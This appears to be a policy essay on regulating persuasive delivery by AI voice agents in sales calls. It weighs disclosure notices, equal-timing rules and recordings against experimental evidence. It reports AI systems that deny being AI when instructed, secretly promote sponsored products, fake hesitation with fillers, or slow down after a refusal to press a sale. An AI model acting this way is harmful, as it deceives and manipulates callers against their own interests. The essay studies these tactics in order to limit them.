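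It is much harder to prove that a voice agent's delivery changed one person's decision than to prove that it changed some decisions in a group. Suppose a randomised trial showed that the delivery raised renewals from 30 to 35 per cent, and assume that it put nobody off. Of every 35 people who renewed, 30 would have done so anyway, so the chance that the delivery explained any particular renewal would be one in seven. A court that needed to find this more likely than not would reject a customer's claim unless she had other evidence. The statistics alone would be enough only if the delivery more than doubled the renewal rate.

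A regulator with data from the same trial could cite the overall rise in renewals without showing which ones the voice's delivery caused. That would be strong evidence under the EU directive, which concerns likely effects on consumers in general, and useful evidence of injury under the FTC Act. But the company holds the recordings, the prompt and the renewal figures. An outsider with one transcript would have almost no evidence to bring to court, because the words in it were true.

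## Whether disclosure and other limits would work

Most of the rules that clearly apply to an AI's phone calls require a notice, so their effectiveness depends largely on how notices affect listeners. A company could tell a caller that the voice belongs to an AI, that the AI is working for the seller, or that its delivery is meant to get her to agree. Far more research covers notices about the AI than notices about its delivery.

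### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

In the best-known study, *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured sales call from either a bot or a human worker. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When bots said at the start that they were bots, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

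Customers who heard the notice were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The notice changed what people did by triggering a dislike of machines, which would put them off a good offer as readily as a bad one. The offers were the loan renewals that Choi and colleagues describe as attractive, so some customers may have lost out by refusing.

Sales fell less when the notice came late in the call or when the customer had used AI before. Many more people have now used AI, so repeating the experiment would probably show a smaller drop.

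A later field experiment did find a smaller effect, although it measured something different. Xu, Dai and Yan, in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a bot phone 11,000 Chinese truck drivers to offer them loads. Some calls began with a notice that the caller was an AI. Some included fillers, such as "that, uh…", or interjections, such as "super!" The figures in Xu and colleagues' online appendix show how each version changed the results, in percentage points, compared with a plain call that had no notice:

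| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to accept |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | −11.1 | +0.8 |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and AI notice | +1.8 | +15.0 |

The notice alone made drivers less likely to respond but had no significant effect on whether they intended to accept. The drivers may have cared less than Luo's customers about who was calling, because the bot was offering them work and a person would negotiate the price later.

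*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, concludes that human-sounding speech helps about equally with or without a notice. That is true of drivers' intention to accept, but not of responses. In calls with both fillers and interjections, the notice still cut responses by 5.5 points, half as much as in the plain calls.

A company that has to disclose its use of AI can therefore recover much of what it loses if it makes the AI sound more human, so disclosure rules may encourage the kind of delivery that weakens them. The fillers were also slightly deceptive. In one call the bot hesitated before naming the cities on a route, as if trying to remember them, although the software already had the order. Because fillers and interjections add words, the test did not compare different deliveries of the same words.

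In text, notices about AI seem to have almost no effect on persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages changed the views of 1,601 Americans by about 10 percentage points on average, whether or not a label attributed them to AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a prominent label in live typed conversations with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved attitudes by 13.1 points out of 100 with the label and 12.6 without it.

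The label gave these people very little new information, because 98 to 99 per cent recognised the chatbot as an AI without it. Someone answering a telephone call may be less sure. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that AI-generated voices now sound as human as real ones. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who talked for several minutes to a property caller named "Daniel" before she realised it was an AI. A notice at the start would have given her new information, even if it didn't make Daniel less persuasive.

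It is easy to tell callers that they are talking to an AI. In August 2026 Zeeg, a small vendor, began adding a notice to the opening message of every new phone agent, according to *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start*. But Zeeg's customers can edit that message, so they could presumably remove the notice.

Asking the agent what it is may not help either. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether they were human. When instructed only to be helpful, most admitted to being AI nearly every time. When given a persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most of the text models admitted it less than half the time. When they were instructed never to admit it, the rate in text fell below 1.5 per cent. GPT-4o admitted it more often in speech than in writing, while Hume's voice model showed no consistent difference. These models are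 now old, but a regulator could easily repeat the test by ringing a company's agent and asking.

### Telling people whom it works for

A customer who calls her internet provider already knows whom its agent works for. She would learn more from a disclosure of this kind if she asked a general assistant to recommend a provider and one of the providers was paying for the recommendation.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested a similar situation in text. People chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that secretly promoted a fifth of the titles, picked at random. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 61.2 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top. Another group used an equally persuasive chatbot but was warned that it would promote certain products, each of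 which was labelled "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book.

The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. The published margins of error allow for anything from a drop of about 12 points to a small increase, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it didn't bring choices back close to the level of the search page.

The warning made people better at recognising the promotion. The average score for accurately identifying the promoted books rose from 17.9 to 35.1 per cent. Most of the promotion still went undetected, even though the labels had been on the screen.

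### Telling people how it persuades

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed one group the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a named policy using facts and evidence, and to conceal that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot then moved attitudes by only 6.3 points, about half as much as with the AI label alone. People argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

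This may have worked better than the warning about sponsored books because shoppers are used to advertising but are surprised to read a secret instruction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect could fade as people get used to such notices. They also can't tell whether people reacted to the chatbot's aim, its method or the instruction to hide both.

An equivalent notice about delivery might say, "This voice slows down and leaves a silence after you refuse, because that increases sales." The text experiment gives some reason to expect such a notice to reduce the voice's influence, but it might not, for several reasons.

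People can resist an argument by thinking of a counterargument, but they have no obvious way to do this with a low pitch. Listeners in Van Zant and Berger's study were persuaded even when they could tell that the speaker was trying to persuade them. Zhang and colleagues found that participants got better at recognising the different voice styles with repetition but remained susceptible to them.

People may also misjudge what influenced them. *The shallow of your smile* (Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier, 2022) describes an experiment in which mock patients phoned a medical emergency line. When software made a caller's voice sound more dominant, doctors responded more urgently but attributed this to the caller's medical condition. A customer who had heard a notice about tone could similarly attribute her decision to liking the offer rather than to the tone.

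A notice about how an AI speaks could also make people reject good information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot mainly used facts and evidence, so their notice reduced the effect of reasons that people could have checked. If an agent speaks slowly to help a caller who is hard of hearing, telling her that its pace is a sales technique could make her distrust an accurate account of a contract.

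### Treating a yes and a no alike

A rule could limit an agent's delivery instead of requiring a warning about it. For example, it could require the agent to respond with the same tone and timing whether a caller accepts or refuses. The agent could still sound warm, but it couldn't sound quick and cheerful about a renewal but slow and disappointed about a cancellation.

Timing would be fairly easy to check. Suppose a rule allowed an AI's average reply gaps after acceptances and after refusals to differ by no more than 0.2 seconds. If individual gaps typically varied by 0.4 seconds around their average, a regulator could measure the difference to within about 0.11 seconds with 100 test calls of each kind. It wouldn't have to prove that the delay changed anyone's decision, and such proof could take thousands of callers. Tone would be harder to check because listeners and automated judges can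 disagree about whether a voice sounds disappointed.

Sometimes the difference is justified, since someone who cancels because her husband has died should get a gentler answer than someone who renews. The rule would have to apply to averages over many calls, with exceptions for reasons unrelated to the sale. It would also do nothing about a voice that is equally persuasive with everyone. A second rule could at least require companies to read out competing options in the same voice, which would prevent the contrast that may have helped Zhang's authoritative voice.

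### A plain voice and time to decide

Another possible limit would apply only when the caller is about to agree to a contract. The agent would switch to a fixed voice with an even pace, read out the contract's price, its length and how to cancel, and then wait for an answer. At 148 words a minute, a 60-word summary would take about 24 seconds. A regulator could check compliance by listening to that part of the recording.

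A plain voice can still persuade. Pias and colleagues found that a neutral voice was at least as effective as an emotional one, and any voice may add some credibility. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment with 2,165 Americans, people rated a system's information as more accurate when they both heard and read it than when they only read it. Gausen and colleagues cite research by Voorveld and others in which synthetic speech was more persuasive than equivalent text. Sending the terms by text message as well would let the caller check them without the voice. Reading the terms in a plain voice would also come after the persuasive part of the call, when the caller may already have made up her mind.

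A waiting period would give her time to reconsider. OpenAI's 2024 trial of spoken persuasion offers some support for this, because the change in people's opinions had almost disappeared a week later. Purchases may be harder to undo. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and they chose again after learning which books were sponsored. In the groups that had dealt with a persuasive chatbot, roughly a third first wanted to keep their book. That share fell by only about 5 percentage points, so perhaps one in seven of them changed their minds. They learned about the sponsorship straight away, though, so this tests the effect of an explanation more than that of time.

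Waiting would inconvenience someone who needs a connection today. The contract could instead start at once and let her cancel free of charge for several days, without talking to the agent again. This would be easy to enforce, but it relies on her getting round to cancelling.

### Letting callers choose the voice

Some products already let users adjust how or when the AI speaks. OpenAI says people can ask GPT-Live to slow down or stay quiet and listen, and Pias and colleagues note that Amazon's Alexa has an adjustable speaking rate. Pias's and Zhang's teams both recommend giving users more control over how a voice sounds.

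Giving callers control over the agent's speaking speed is probably the most useful measure, because very fast speech makes arguments hard to judge. It is easy to provide, and a tester can check it by asking the agent to slow down. The agent would need to mention the option, because many callers wouldn't otherwise think to ask.

Letting people choose a voice's style is less likely to protect them, since Zhang's participants were poor judges of which voice would influence them. The researchers also warn that people may trust what they hear more if they like the voice. A company that records each customer's choice learns something about how to sell to them.

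### What a model may learn and respond to

A rule against using sales to reward how a model speaks would address tactics that emerge in training without anyone asking for them. Developers could still reward clear speech, for example by testing whether listeners remember the price.

This rule would be difficult to enforce from outside. An auditor would need the training records, and those might show only a reward for customer satisfaction or call length, either of which could be correlated with sales. A company could also leave the model unchanged, try 20 prompts on its callers and keep the one that sold most. To have much effect, the rule would have to cover choosing prompts and voices by their sales as well as training. That would give it more drawbacks, because it would restrict companies' routine comparisons of product versions, and some of what they learn from these makes calls better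 for everyone.

A ban on adapting to a caller's emotions would remove the most personal kind of pressure. The internet provider's agent could no longer slow down because the woman sounded unsure. But a complete ban would also stop an agent from responding to panic or slurred speech. Guerouaou and colleagues mention a proposal to alter a tired call-centre worker's voice to make callers less aggressive, which might benefit both the worker and the callers.

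It would be better to ban this kind of adaptation only when its purpose is to sell. Testers could have an actor say the same sentences in a confident voice and in a hesitant one, then compare the offers and delivery each voice received. This would work even with a full-duplex model that never labels the caller as hesitant. The hard cases would be responses that help both the caller and the company, such as a soothing tone that calms someone down and also keeps her from cancelling.

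### Recordings and watermarks

Most of the other rules would be hard to enforce without audio logs, though the logs themselves would not limit an agent's delivery. A useful log would keep the caller and the agent on separate channels and record which model, voice and prompt the company was using. At ordinary telephone quality, a five-minute call on two channels needs about 4.8 megabytes, so a million calls would need less than five terabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because a voice can reveal a person's identity and sometimes their health. Companies could keep a random sample for auditors and delete the rest once any period for complaints has ended.

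An inaudible watermark can let software detect synthetic audio. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has put one called SynthID in supported GPT-Live audio, including audio from its developer service, and anyone can check a file with OpenAI's public tool. This could help an investigator establish that a recording came from an OpenAI model.

Watermarking would do much less for someone in the middle of a call. Gausen and colleagues describe detection in live audio as an unsolved problem, and a watermark also has to survive compression. Even with perfect detection, a hurried reading of the contract terms would have the same watermark as a careful one.

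### What people say they would accept

Public attitudes depend a good deal on who is changing the voice and why. Guerouaou and colleagues asked 303 people, mostly young, Western and educated, about an imaginary device that could make a voice sound happier, calmer or less angry. They rated the acceptability of its open use at 6.49, on a scale with a midpoint of 5. They rated medical uses slightly higher than uses that enhanced a healthy person's abilities.

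They also found it acceptable (6.08) for someone using the device to hide its purpose from the people they were talking to, but they rejected hiding its purpose from the user (3.3). These ratings are weak evidence of whether people would accept a company tuning its agent's voice to sell them something without telling them, because the scenarios were about individuals changing how voices sound, many of them for a sympathetic reason.

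People are warier when the technology reads emotions for someone else's benefit. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) reports a representative survey of 2,068 British adults, in which large majorities worried about manipulation through emotion profiling on social media and through toys that respond to a child's face and speech. Of Zhang's 36 participants, 20 strongly disliked voices that conveyed false urgency.

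Learning how a system works may also change what people accept. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it after seeing the chatbot's instructions. The AI label alone did not have this effect. People who approve of a persuasive voice in general might therefore feel differently about one whose instructions they had read.

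### The case against limits

The fact that no voice is neutral is a good argument against banning all influence through delivery, but a rule could still compare an agent's delivery in one situation with its delivery in another. A regulator can check whether an agent takes longer to reply when a user refuses than when a user accepts, without deciding how long the ideal pause would be.

Expressive voices also have beneficial uses. Guerouaou and colleagues cite patients with motor neurone disease, who may rely on a synthetic voice and have no other easy way to sound pleased. Zhang and colleagues see uses for an empathetic tone in mental-health support and a confident one in emergency alerts. A general limit on warmth or confidence would make these services worse, so it makes more sense to restrict vocal delivery in sales, particularly when the customer is about to agree.

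Human sellers use their voices too. Guerouaou and colleagues cite studies in which shop staff who seemed genuinely cheerful sold more mobile phones and negotiators who faked anger got better prices. But a salesman has only so many customers, and his manner changes when he is tired or feels sorry for someone. A company using voice AI can test different pauses on a million callers and then use the most effective one on every call. It may also be able to adjust the voice to each caller, perhaps by making it resemble the caller's own. These differences may justify forbidding software to do what a salesman does every day, even though such a rule can seem unfair.

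The difference between voice AI and human agents is partly one of degree, since call centres already coach their staff and monitor their calls. That is a reason to apply some of the limits to people as well. For example, a rule that cancelling must be as quick and easy as renewing could cover both without mentioning AI.

A stronger objection is that the evidence is thin. No trial has yet shown that a live AI's timing changes what people agree to, and laboratory results can greatly overstate effects in ordinary life. In Kalla's eight-week trial, covert persuasion by text had little effect. Kalla concludes that AI companies would have to persuade people openly to have much influence, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. Although a sales call is open about its subject, the caller may still not know why the agent has gone quiet.

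A costly measure, such as a compulsory wait before every contract, would be hard to justify with so little evidence. Equal timing and a clear reading of the terms are easier to defend, because they would cost honest companies very little even if delivery had hardly any effect. Keeping a sample of recordings would also help produce the missing evidence.

Rules on tone could also restrict free speech. If "manipulative" voices were banned, developers would have to guess what a regulator might object to, and might make every voice flat. A charity appealing for famine relief has good reason to sound upset. American courts also protect political speech more strongly than advertising. A limit on how long a voice AI waits to reply after a customer refuses a contract would avoid most of these problems, because it can be specified in seconds and leaves the company free to choose its words.
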